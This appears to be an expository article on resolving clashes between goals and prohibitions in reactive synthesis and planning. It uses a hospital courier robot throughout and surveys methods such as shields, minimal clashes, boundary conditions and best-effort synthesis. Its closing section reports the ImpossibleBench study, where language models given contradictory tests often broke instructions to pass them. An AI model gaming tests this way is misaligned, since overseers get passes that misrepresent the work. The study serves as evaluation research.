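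When the robot is about to take "short" at the first dock, a filter has no information about what the robot would have done at the second. Allowing "short" at both docks lets some robots exceed the limit, while blocking it at either dock interferes with a robot that was within the limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable strategy alone. When the threshold is 0, a single shield can do both.

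Heck and colleagues therefore offer compromises. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the agent's choices on other branches. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a shield that permits no added risk. Their "optimistic" shield assumes the best, so it never interferes with an acceptable strategy, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. A third option is to decide in advance where the agent may take the permitted risk, for instance by allowing "short" only at the first dock.

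Randomised strategies are also difficult to check, because a filter that receives only the courier's choice of "long" can't distinguish a robot that tossed a coin from one that always takes the lift. Heck and colleagues' shields need the probabilities that the agent assigns to its actions, so a hospital could use the shields only with a robot that provides those probabilities.

### Small risks over many runs

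A threshold for one run also leaves out how many runs there will be. Suppose the courier keeps to its limit of 0.05 by taking "long" with probability 0.5 each day, and the lift's failures are independent. The probability that it enters the ward at least once in 30 days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

To keep the probability for the whole month at 0.05, the hospital would have to lower the daily limit to about 0.0017. The courier could then deliver on fewer than one day in fifty, based on its trade-off curve.

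## Finding a clash and removing it

When a checker finds that a goal and a prohibition are incompatible, the designer has to change one or the other. The verdict alone gives little help in choosing what to change, because a real specification may contain dozens of requirements and often only a few of them clash. The designer also needs to know which ones clash and how the environment can act to prevent the agent from meeting them all.

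### Minimal clashes

Take the courier with "ramp", the action that always leads from the dock to the lobby, and suppose the hospital now bans the robot from the lobby as well. The robot has three requirements, and it can guarantee any two of them:

| Requirements | Strategy |
|---|---|
| reach P, avoid W | "ramp", then "on" |
| reach P, avoid L | "short", then "on" |
| avoid W, avoid L | wait forever |

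The agent can't guarantee all three requirements, because every way to the pharmacy goes through the lobby or the ward. The requirements form a minimal clash because the agent can guarantee any smaller selection of them. Synthesis researchers call such a set an unrealisable core, and planning researchers call it a minimal unsolvable subset.

Removing any one member of a minimal clash makes the rest compatible, so the clash can't be attributed to a single member. For example, the ban on the lobby causes no clash in a hospital that lets robots through the ward.

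### Finding one by deletion

Adding a requirement never removes a clash, because it only rules out more strategies. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) describes a simple algorithm that relies on this. It leaves out one requirement at a time and checks whether the agent can guarantee the remaining ones. If the agent still can't, the algorithm deletes that requirement permanently. Otherwise it puts the requirement back.

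Suppose the hospital adds a fourth requirement, that the robot may wait at most twice. The robot can't halt at will, so it then has to leave the dock. The algorithm makes four checks:

| Left out | Still required | Can the robot guarantee them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach P | wait at most twice, avoid W, avoid L | no | delete |
| wait at most twice | avoid W, avoid L | yes, by waiting | keep |
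| avoid W | wait at most twice, avoid L | yes, by "short" | keep |
| avoid L | wait at most twice, avoid W | yes, by "ramp" | keep |

The algorithm has found a minimal clash that doesn't involve the pharmacy. A robot that must leave the dock but may not enter the lobby or the ward has nowhere to go. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries deletions. If it had started with the limit on waiting, it would have deleted that limit and returned the earlier clash.

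The algorithm needs only one pass through the requirements, because it keeps a requirement only if the others were compatible without it, and later deletions can't make those others clash. For n requirements, it therefore needs n checks, plus one at the start to establish that there is a clash. Twenty requirements take 21 checks, although there are over a million possible selections.

Each check may require solving a large game, so researchers have looked for ways to run fewer checks or make each one faster. Delta debugging tests whole blocks of requirements at once. The number of checks it needs grows with the logarithm of n in the best case and with the square of n in the worst. Maoz and Shalom's algorithm, QuickCore, uses delta debugging but first tries to do without any requirements that something must happen again and again, because these slow the checks. It tests requirements about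 the starting state last. These don't affect the winning region, so QuickCore computes that region once and uses it to test them all.

Maoz and Shalom tested QuickCore on 40 unrealisable specifications that third-year students had written for Lego robots, and on 30 synthetic ones of various sizes. Among the 26 specifications from the later of two student classes, QuickCore was about a third slower than delta debugging when delta debugging needed less than a tenth of a second. Where delta debugging needed more than 100 seconds, QuickCore took 1.5% as long on average.

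Most of the specifications had more than one minimal clash. The paper's running example, a controller for a lift with three floors, has six. The lift must visit every floor again and again, and it must not move up when nobody has pressed a button. If people keep pressing buttons, the lift can meet both requirements, so the specification is satisfiable. But if nobody presses a button, a lift that starts on the first floor has to stay there.

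The ban on moving up without a request belongs to all six clashes, so it is the only requirement that the designer could remove or weaken on its own to make the specification realisable. There can be exponentially many clashes, but a program can find the members they all share without listing every clash. It takes one minimal clash and, for each member, checks whether the full specification is realisable without that member. If it is, the member belongs to every clash. In the courier's case, this test finds the bans on the ward and the lobby.

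Deletion can give a wrong answer if a tool has translated the designer's requirements into simpler ones. Maoz and Shalom give an example in which a signal b must start on and must always match another signal, a, which starts off. A tool that treats the definition of a as background reports a clash between the two requirements on b. Those two are compatible if a may start on, so the diagnosis omits the line that makes them clash. Their program instead traces each translated piece back to the line the designer wrote.

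### When there are hundreds of clashes

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, pair each minimal clash with ways to remove it. A minimal correction is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The only minimal clash is {dinner, match}, and the minimal corrections are {dinner} and {match}.

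In general, a minimal correction is a set of requirements that contains at least one member of every minimal clash and no superfluous members. The courier with four requirements has three minimal corrections: drop the ban on the ward, drop the ban on the lobby, or drop both the delivery and the limit on waiting. After a minimal correction, the remaining requirements can all be met together, but restoring any dropped requirement would create a clash.

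Because the lists can be long, planning tools select from them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) gives a delivery problem with ten minimal clashes, each of two to four properties. A user who asks why the plan doesn't avoid a certain road learns that avoiding it would prevent one truck from delivering two particular packages. If adding a requirement makes the problem unsolvable, the tool can limit its report to the clashes that involve that requirement.

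Fouilhé and colleagues tested how well people use such explanations. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth points. The goals had 224 minimal clashes and 313 minimal corrections. One group of 65 picked questions from a fixed list, and the other 66 could also ask in their own words. For the second group, a language model translated the questions into formal queries and the answers back, while a conventional planner worked out the clashes.

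The groups scored 20.5 and 20.8 points on average, out of a possible 27, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 19 of the 131 people found the best selection. But the group with the language model rated the explanations as more helpful. Everyone had access to some form of explanation, so the study doesn't measure how much explanations helped, although Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study in which having them was better than having none.

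For some problems, a place explains the clash better than a list of goals. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for a set of states that every successful run must pass through and that the agent can't reach. For the courier with both bans, this set is {L, W}, and marking it on a map of the building is enough to show why the courier can't succeed.

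### Replaying the environment's moves

A minimal clash identifies the requirements involved, but if the environment has choices, the designer may still not see how those choices can defeat the agent. A counterstrategy shows how, by giving a rule for choosing the environment's moves that defeats every strategy the agent could use.

For the original courier, the counterstrategy is to make the lift fail whenever the robot uses it, so every way of leaving the dock leads into the ward. A designer who doubts this can play the robot's part against a program that follows the counterstrategy.

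When the agent can see the current state, the fixed-point computations described earlier yield a counterstrategy whenever they find that no winning strategy exists. When it can see only part of the state, there may be neither a winning strategy nor a counterstrategy. With the two landings that look alike, no robot can guarantee a safe delivery, but no choice of landing defeats every robot. A robot that goes left succeeds if the lift always stops at A, and one that goes right succeeds if it always stops at B.

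A counterstrategy that reacts to everything the agent does can be too large to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for short counterstrategies. A shield, the kind of filter discussed earlier, cannot enforce a prohibition if the environment can force a breach whatever the shield does.

In one of their examples, the environment picks a whole number x at each step, and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. If x is 2 or more, y must be below x at the same step. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because at the second step y would have to be above 1 and below 2.

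This counterstrategy is a fixed list of moves that works however the system answers. Rodríguez and colleagues call such an explanation unconditional. In a conditional explanation, the environment's later moves may depend on the system's earlier answers. For k steps, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers:

Unconditional: ∃x₀ ∃x₁ … ∃xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₖ₋₁: the run breaks the specification

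Conditional: ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … ∃xₖ₋₁ ∀yₖ₋₁: the run breaks the specification

Every unrealisable safety specification in this setting has a conditional explanation of some length, but it may have no unconditional one. Failing to find an unconditional explanation therefore doesn't show that a shield exists.

They illustrate both kinds with a drone that must avoid obstacles in the wind. An unconditional explanation shows the wind pushing the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does, so the designer has allowed for too strong a wind. In a conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then drives it into an obstacle. The specification therefore lets the wind reverse from one step to the next, which real wind may not do.

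Rodríguez and colleagues timed the search on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, one with a counterstrategy of the required length and one without. Their faster method took between 8 and 14 seconds to search for fixed lists of up to 100 steps, not counting the 3 to 7 seconds it first needs to translate numbers into true-or-false variables. With translation included, it was about as fast as the simpler method, which works with the numbers directly. Searching for conditional explanations took far longer, between six minutes and an hour and a half with only ten steps, and with twenty steps the search finished on only half of the 16 versions. The experiment measured only running time, so the examples are the main evidence that engineers would find these explanations useful.

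### Goals that clash in particular circumstances

Software engineers often discover clashes before anyone has written a full model of the environment. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) studies the inconsistencies that arise when goals come from many stakeholders. One kind, called divergence, occurs when goals are consistent in general but contradict each other in certain circumstances. A description of those circumstances is called a boundary condition.

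Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, use the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must be on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane. With hw for high water, m for methane and po for "pump on":

□(hw → ○po) and □(m → ○¬po)

The pump can meet both goals if high water and methane never occur together. The boundary condition is ◇(hw ∧ m), because after such a moment the pump would have to be both on and off. A formula counts as a boundary condition if it meets three tests:

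1. Together with the known facts about the environment, it contradicts the full set of goals.
2. If we leave out any one goal, the contradiction disappears.
3. It is not simply the negation of the goals.

The second test applies the idea of a minimal clash to one set of circumstances. The third rules out the useless answer that the goals conflict whenever somebody breaks one of them.

The original courier also has a boundary condition, "the lift fails every time the robot uses it". If the lift behaves this way, as it does in the counterstrategy, the robot can meet either requirement but not both.

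A goal and a prohibition can be compatible even when they have a boundary condition, because the definition of a boundary condition doesn't depend on who controls the circumstances. For the courier with a ramp, "the lift always fails and the robot never uses the ramp" passes all three tests, but the goal and the prohibition are compatible because the robot can use the ramp. A boundary condition proves incompatibility only if the environment can bring it about whatever the agent does, as it can with water and methane in the mine.

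Degiovanni and colleagues wrote a program that finds boundary conditions. It builds a graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals, then describes the situations the graph leaves out. Earlier methods worked only for goals that matched certain templates. The program's conditions are more general, which is not always an advantage. For a simplified pump that reacts at once, its condition covers high water with methane, but also methane with the pump on and high water with the pump off. The last two only describe a pump that has broken a rule.

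*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) similarly criticizes some other boundary conditions for the pump. They satisfy the definition, but an engineer learns more from "high water and methane", which names the events that cause the conflict.

### Four ways to repair the courier

Once the designer understands a clash, they can change the goal, the prohibition, the repertoire or the assumptions about the environment. Any one of these changes can make the original courier's requirements compatible.

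| Repair | Change | Strategy that now works |
|---|---|---|
| weaken the goal | staff may collect the goods at the dock instead | wait |
| narrow the prohibition | the robot may enter the ward if the lift fails | "long", then "on" |
| enlarge the repertoire | build the ramp | "ramp", then "on" |
| assume more | the lift never fails | "long", then "on" |

Weakening the goal achieves little here. The robot can guarantee that it stays out of the ward only by waiting forever, so waiting must satisfy the new goal. "Deliver if the lift works" isn't weak enough, because the robot can't find out whether the lift works without risking entering the ward.

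In the mine, a small change is enough, and the boundary condition shows where to make it. The designer can require the pump to be on when the water is high and there is no methane:

□((hw ∧ ¬m) → ○po)

Alternatively, the designer can narrow the prohibition, so that methane stops the pump only when the water is not high. The first repair risks a flood and the second lets the pump run in methane, so somebody who knows the mine has to choose between them. Engineers usually identify the conflicts, rank them by likelihood and severity, and then change the specification. *ACoRe* (2023) automates the last step by proposing changed goals, although an engineer still has to judge whether a proposal keeps what mattered in the original.

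For the courier, adding an exception for lift failures has the same effect as banning the action "short" instead of the ward. If the ban exists to prevent infection, this repair removes that protection on exactly the runs that caused the clash.

A new action avoids that sacrifice but may cost money. The winning region shows which actions would help. The robot can already guarantee success from the lobby and the pharmacy, so a new action at the dock removes the clash if and only if every possible outcome puts the robot in one of those two places.

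Pacheck, Moarref and Kress-Gazit (2020) automated this kind of search for robots in *Finding Missing Skills for High-Level Behaviors*. Given a task in temporal logic that a robot can't guarantee with its present skills, their algorithms suggest new or modified skills that would make the task achievable. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a physical robot and a simulated arm.

A suggested skill may be impossible to build. For the courier, a search that looks only at states could propose moving directly from the dock to the pharmacy through a solid wall. In *Physically Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022), Pacheck and Kress-Gazit therefore try to implement each suggestion by modifying the robot's existing skills. If this fails, the program adds the failure as a constraint and searches for another suggestion.

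### Assumptions that the environment can keep

Assuming that the lift never fails is the repair that changes the design least, because the robot and the building stay as they are, but it in effect makes someone else responsible for part of the requirement. Letier and van Lamsweerde treat a goal assigned to an agent in the environment as an assumption, which the software can't enforce. The hospital then needs a maintenance team that can keep the lift working, or good evidence that it won't fail.

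An assumption can also be faulty as a piece of logic. Suppose the designer assumes that the lift will take the robot to the lobby at some point, and writes:

◇L → (◇P ∧ □¬W)

The robot can satisfy this formula by waiting at the dock forever. It then never reaches the lobby, so the assumption is false and the implication is true. A synthesis program would report success and return a strategy in which the robot never delivers anything. The robot can make the assumption false even though it looks like a statement about the lift.

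Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, rule out such assumptions. They interpret an assumption as the set of environment strategies that make it true whatever the agent does. If there are no such strategies, the assumption is not legitimate. Their example is the assumption that the agent will eventually perform a certain action, which no environment strategy can guarantee because the agent may choose not to.

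A legitimate version for the courier is that whenever the robot takes "long", it arrives in the lobby:

□(long → ○L)

The lift can satisfy this assumption even if the robot never uses the lift. Waiting forever no longer satisfies the implication, because the assumption stays true while the goods stay at the dock, so the robot has to take "long" and then "on".

Checking whether an assumption is legitimate is a synthesis problem with the roles reversed, since the program has to find a strategy for the environment. In general this is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. Two common kinds of assumption are always legitimate. One is a description of what each action may do, like the table for the courier's building. The other is fairness, which here means that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action follows infinitely often.

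If a failed lift only returned the robot to the dock, fairness would make the courier's requirements compatible, because the robot could keep trying. In the original building, fairness doesn't help, since the first failure takes the robot into the ward.

Even with a legitimate assumption, requiring "if the assumption holds, then the goal" is stricter than requiring the agent to meet the goal in every environment that keeps the assumption. The implication also covers environments that could break the assumption but happen not to on a particular run. Aminof and colleagues proved that this difference never affects whether a suitable strategy exists. A designer can therefore use the implication to find one, as long as the assumption has passed the legitimacy check.

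Neither version restricts what the agent does after the environment has broken the assumption. If the lift fails and leaves the robot in the ward, the robot could stay there all night without violating its specification.

### Designing prohibitions before the goals are known

When several agents share a building, each agent is part of the others' environment, so the others can plan on the assumption that it will obey its prohibitions. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. It is useful if each agent still has a guaranteed way to get from any state in a chosen set of important states to any other, provided the other agents obey the law. Designers can therefore choose a law before they know which of these states an agent will need to reach.

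Suppose two courier robots start at the east and west ends of a building and have to change places. They can use a north or a south corridor, but they collide if they enter the same one at the same time. Without a law, neither robot can guarantee a safe crossing, because the other may pick the same corridor. If a law closes the north corridor to both, they may still collide in the south one, and if it closes both corridors, neither can cross. A law that sends eastbound robots through the north corridor and westbound robots through the south corridor lets each robot guarantee a safe crossing.

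With several agents, adding a prohibition can make a goal achievable, because prohibiting others' actions rules out outcomes that an agent would otherwise have to allow for. This never happens with a single agent, because a new prohibition only removes strategies. A designer therefore can't find a useful law by deleting prohibitions one at a time, since a law can fail by having too few prohibitions as well as too many.

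Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful social law is NP-complete in general, though an algorithm can find one in polynomial time under certain restrictions they identified. Checking a proposed law is comparatively easy, because the designer can test each pair of important states separately. The difficulty is the number of possible laws. With ten states and four actions, the designer can permit or forbid each of forty state-action combinations, which gives more than a trillion laws.

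## Acting when the goal and the prohibition cannot both be guaranteed

Sometimes nobody can repair a clash before the agent has to act. The hospital may have no money for a ramp while the courier robot is at the dock with goods to deliver.

The simplest policy is to treat the prohibition as fixed and give up the goal. The original courier then waits at the dock, stays out of the ward on every run and never delivers. Other policies are meant to preserve more of the specification. They use different criteria for a good result, and some send the robot towards the ward.

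### Guaranteeing as many requirements as possible

When two of an agent's many requirements clash, giving up on all of them is wasteful. The agent can instead guarantee a largest achievable set, meaning one to which it can't add another requirement without losing the guarantee. The courier has two such sets, {reach P} and {avoid W}.

De Giacomo and colleagues, in their work on goals that arrive during a run, suggest looking for such a set when a new goal clashes with the old ones. They warn that the search may have to try exponentially many combinations, each of which is a synthesis problem. The method of Weinhuber and colleagues handles all the combinations together. It builds one game that tracks every requirement, then computes a single fixed point over pairs (s, C), where s is a state of the game and C is a set of requirements:

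Win₀ = {(s, C) : a run that stops at s satisfies everything in C}

Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {(s, C) : some action leads only to states s′ with (s′, C) ∈ Winᵢ}

When the computation ends, it has found every pair for which the agent can guarantee all of C from s. For the courier, the game's state records whether the robot has been in the ward:

| Where the robot is | What it satisfies if it stops there | What it can guarantee from there |
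|---|---|---|
| P, without having visited W | both | both |
| P, after visiting W | reach P | reach P |
| L | avoid W | both |
| W | neither | reach P |
| D | avoid W | either one, but not both |

Storing every pair would take a lot of space, since 17 requirements already have 131,072 subsets. The method avoids this by using monotonicity: an agent that can guarantee a set of requirements can also guarantee every subset of it. Each requirement i gets a variable kᵢ, which is true if the requirement is in C. One formula then describes all the starting pairs:

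(k₁ → requirement 1 holds at s) ∧ … ∧ (kₙ → requirement n holds at s)

The formula forces a requirement's variable to be false if the requirement fails at s and otherwise lets it take either value, so one short formula covers all subsets of the requirements. For the courier at the dock, the final formula is ¬k_P ∨ ¬k_W, which allows any selection that omits at least one of the two requirements. The program picks a selection with as many true variables as possible and extracts a strategy for it.

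Weinhuber and colleagues compared their program with an older one that checks the sets individually, skipping any set that contains a smaller one already found to be unrealisable. The new program was faster on every problem, and they report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude. But the only speed-up of more than a hundredfold came on a problem with 16 states, which the older program solved in about a hundredth of a second. On problems with over a million states, the new program was between 1.6 and 9.3 times as fast. On the largest problem, with seven requirements and 105 million states, it took about 10 minutes instead of 82.

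### Committing in advance or counting afterwards

Cao and colleagues distinguish two aims using the example of a robot that should visit five equally important rooms. One path is sure to take it to Room 1. On the other path, a switch the robot doesn't control determines whether it can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

The first aim, max-guarantee, is to commit in advance to the most valuable set of requirements that the agent can meet on every run. The robot then chooses Room 1, because it can't guarantee a visit to any other particular room. The second, max-observation, is to maximize the total value of the requirements met in the worst run. The robot then takes the other path, where it always visits two rooms. In an incremental version of max-observation, the agent also raises its target whenever events during the run allow it to guarantee more.

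Cao and colleagues tested their programs on 1,145 unrealisable specifications, with a limit of five minutes each. The max-guarantee program solved 1,060, and three programs for max-observation solved between 1,005 and 1,008. Max-observation ensured a higher value on only 16 specifications, so the choice of aim rarely mattered on this set. Max-observation was also harder to compute in some cases. For example, if the best achievable result is to meet 16 of 20 requirements, 4,845 different selections of requirements count as success.

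The courier shows a weakness that both aims share. Let p be the value of delivering and w the value of staying out of the ward:

| Strategy | Value if the lift works | Value if the lift fails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | w | w | w |
| "short", then "on" | p | p | p |
| "long", then "on" | p + w | p | p |

If w is larger than p, the robot waits. If p is larger, it leaves the dock, but "short" and "long" tie, even though "short" always leads into the ward and "long" does so only when the lift fails. The incremental version doesn't break the tie, because once a robot has taken "short", a delivery is the most it can still achieve, so it does the best it can at every step.

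Like penalties in reinforcement learning, weights also allow a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh the prohibition. A designer who doesn't want this can use Cao and colleagues' method to guarantee some requirements and maximise the value of the rest. If the ban on the ward must be guaranteed, the original courier waits, however valuable the delivery.

### Hard and soft requirements

*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) divides a specification into hard requirements, which the agent must meet on every run, and soft ones, which it meets as far as it can. In the paper's main example, a museum robot must keep leading visitors through two exhibitions. It should preferably stay out of the staff office, but the key to the second exhibition is in there. The tour is a hard requirement and the ban on the office is a soft one, so the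 robot has to break the ban to get the key.

A robot that enters the office once is better than one that keeps going back. Dimitrova and colleagues therefore give each soft requirement one of four grades, based on the strategy's worst run:

| Grade | Meaning for the ban on the office |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | the robot never enters |
| (0, 1, 1) | it may enter, but after some point it stays out for good |
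| (0, 0, 1) | it may keep coming back forever, but it always leaves again |
| (0, 0, 0) | it may end up staying there forever |

To find a good strategy, their program limits the strategy's number of states and translates the problem into logical clauses, some compulsory and others weighted. A standard solver then looks for a solution that satisfies every compulsory clause and as much of the total weight of the others as possible. With eight states, the solver took about 48 minutes to find a strategy that enters the office once and then always uses a narrow passage between the exhibitions, even when it is occupied. With ten states, it found a better strategy but reached its two-hour time limit.

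The better strategy alternates between the passage and the library, where visitors are also unwelcome. The researchers' measure rates a strategy higher if it keeps returning to each of two rules than if it always follows one and eventually abandons the other. This preference would flip if the measure compared the grades in the opposite order, and the researchers say the right order depends on the application.

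Suppose the courier's delivery is a hard requirement and the ban on the ward is a soft one. "Short" and "long" then tie again with the grade (0, 1, 1), because each has a run that enters the ward once. If the ban is hard and the delivery is soft, the robot waits. The 2018 method can't express this second version, because its soft requirements must be safety properties and "eventually P" is not one. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) allows any LTL formula to be soft if the designer lists the acceptable weaker versions.

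### Best effort

Judging each strategy by its worst run hides the advantage of "long" over "short". De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, instead compare strategies case by case. Here a case is an environment strategy γ, a rule that fixes how the environment responds to whatever the agent does. For a specification φ, one agent strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does:

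σ₁ dominates σ₂ if, for every γ: when the run of σ₂ against γ satisfies φ, so does the run of σ₁ against γ

Strategy σ₁ strictly dominates σ₂ if σ₁ dominates σ₂ but σ₂ doesn't dominate σ₁. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates, and at least one always exists. If some strategy guarantees the specification, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it.

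In the paper's example, a robot has to build an arch out of blocks that a person can also move. The robot can't guarantee the arch, since the person can always take it apart. Ordinary synthesis would therefore return no strategy, but a best-effort robot keeps building in case the person helps or makes a mistake. In the paper's experiments, computing a best-effort strategy took only slightly longer than computing an ordinary winning one.

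For the courier's combined specification, ◇P ∧ □¬W, the comparison is short:

| Strategy | Lift works | Lift fails |
|---|---|---|
| wait forever | fails | fails |
| "short", then "on" | fails | fails |
| "long", then "on" | succeeds | fails |

"Long" strictly dominates the other two. The robot may wait first, since the lift could fail now and work later, or work now and fail later, but every best-effort strategy eventually takes "long".

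Best effort on the combined specification therefore risks violating the prohibition. The robot could have been sure of staying out of the ward, but it enters the ward whenever the lift fails. This happens because, when "and" joins the two requirements, a run that stays at the dock and a run that goes through the ward count as equal failures. The combined specification also gives the robot no guidance after a failure, so if the ward had a "wait" action, a best-effort robot that ended up there could stay forever.

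The same problem could arise in systems that supervise software agents. In the framework for business processes by De Giacomo and colleagues, a central controller uses strategies that guarantee the agents' goals when such strategies exist, and best-effort strategies otherwise. If a designer wrote the courier's delivery and its ban on the ward as one goal, a monitor that checks whether the robot is following an allowed strategy would raise an alarm as soon as the robot took "short". It would raise no alarm for "long", even if the robot ended up in the ward.

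The designer therefore has to say which part of the specification is hard. If the ban is hard, the robot considers only strategies that guarantee it, and does its best to deliver within that limit. In the original example, the robot then waits. But if a failed lift returned the robot to the dock instead of the ward, "long" would be safe, and the robot would keep trying to deliver. A robot that had given up the goal would stay at the dock even though it could safely try.

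### Goals in tiers

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, extend best effort to an ordered list of objectives, or tiers, each of which includes everything in the tiers below it. At every point in the run, their adaptive strategy guarantees the highest tier it can and, without risking that tier, keeps open the chance of reaching a higher one. If the environment's moves let it guarantee a higher tier, it does so from then on.

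In their example, a cleaning robot has three tiers of goals: clean Office D, clean Lab II as well, and clean Lab II before Office D. The way to the lab leads through gates that the building manager may close at any time, perhaps with the robot inside. A robot that made its best effort on the second tier alone might go to the lab first, get locked in and never clean the office. The adaptive robot gives up the third tier to protect the first. It cleans the office by a route that avoids the gates, then goes to the lab if the gates are open.

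The courier's behaviour depends on which requirement is in the lower tier:

| Lower tier | Higher tier | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| avoid W | avoid W and reach P | waits |
| reach P | reach P and avoid W | takes "long" |

In the second row, "short" and "long" both guarantee the lower tier, but only "long" leaves a chance of reaching the higher one. The tiers therefore favor "long", whereas the worst-case methods left the two tied.

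An adaptive strategy always exists, and the time needed to compute one grows only with the square of the number of tiers. The main restriction is that each tier must include the one below. If a robot has two separate deliveries and the hospital doesn't care which comes first, the designer has to rank them anyway or use a method that works with sets.

### Refusing or doing part of the job

One argument for partial fulfilment is that real environments are rarely as hostile as the opponent in the game. If a hospital lift fails once in ten years, a robot that waits forever because the lift might fail misses every delivery it could have made in between. Partial fulfilment also makes sense when meeting only some of the requirements is still useful. Dimitrova and colleagues test their method on power networks whose generators can't always supply every customer. Their controller always supplies the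 critical customers and serves the others when it can, which is far better than shutting down the network because the full specification is unrealisable.

The case for refusing is that a clash may be a mistake in the specification, or a choice that somebody else should make. The specification "deliver, and stay out of the ward" doesn't rank a missed delivery against a risk of infection. Weights, hard requirements and tiers let the designer supply that ranking, but other methods run without it. For the courier, Weinhuber and colleagues' program could pick either requirement, and best effort on the combined specification takes "long" even if the hospital would never accept the risk. Waiting is also easier to correct than entering the ward, because the robot can still deliver if the hospital builds a ramp or relaxes the ban, but it can't undo a visit.

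Refusing works only if waiting does little harm and somebody reads the report. If the medicine is urgent, waiting can also harm people, and a vehicle on a motorway may have no safe way to stop.

These arguments favour a mixed policy for most agents, in which the agent guarantees the hard requirements, does as much of the rest as it can without risking them, and reports what it leaves undone. For the original courier, this means refusing and reporting. The designer therefore has to give the robot a reporting action, just as it needs "wait" to stay at the dock.

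### Language models given impossible tasks

A synthesis program finds a clash between the goal and the prohibition because its algorithm checks for one. A language model given instructions in English may not make this check, so researchers have to test what it does.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested language models on programming tasks from two existing benchmarks. They changed the automatic tests to contradict each task's written description, either by altering one expected answer or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. No solution that followed the description could pass, so every pass meant that the model had broken its instructions.

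The next table shows how often two OpenAI models did this, as a share of the tasks with contradictory tests. The small tasks each involve a single function, and the large ones involve real software projects with many files.

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | follow the description, don't modify the tests | over 85% | over 85% |
| small | also stop and explain if the tests are wrong | 1% | 33% |
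| large | also stop and explain if the tests are wrong | 54% | 49% |
| large | the same, with a way to hand the task to a human | 9% | 12% |

Clear instructions made a great difference on small tasks but much less on large ones. When Zhong and colleagues loosened the instructions on the large tasks, GPT-5's rate rose only from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

The last row shows the effect of letting the model submit a fixed phrase that ended the task and flagged it for human attention. Without this option, a model whose code failed the tests received the failure messages and had to try again, for up to ten attempts in all. Some violations may therefore have occurred because the model had no way to refuse. However, the option did little to reduce violations by Claude Opus 4.1. It had a relatively small negative effect on ordinary, solvable tasks.

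Zhong and colleagues also tried to prevent violations by restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero, but the models then did worse on solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that passed the tests without following the description. Detecting violations afterwards was less reliable. Other language models reviewing the work caught 86% to 89% of violations on the small tasks and 42% to 65% on the large ones.

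These figures don't show how often the models recognised that a task was impossible. A model that never noticed the contradiction and failed the tests counts as obedient, and so does one that tried and failed to get around them. More capable models generally had higher violation rates, perhaps partly because they are better at getting around tests. Within the Claude family, though, the newer models broke the rules less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

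The benchmark also covers only contradictions between a task's tests and its description, which a model could find by comparing the two. The courier's instructions conflict only because of what the lift might do, so a model would have to work that out before it could detect the conflict. A model that reliably flags contradictory tests might still send the robot to the lift.
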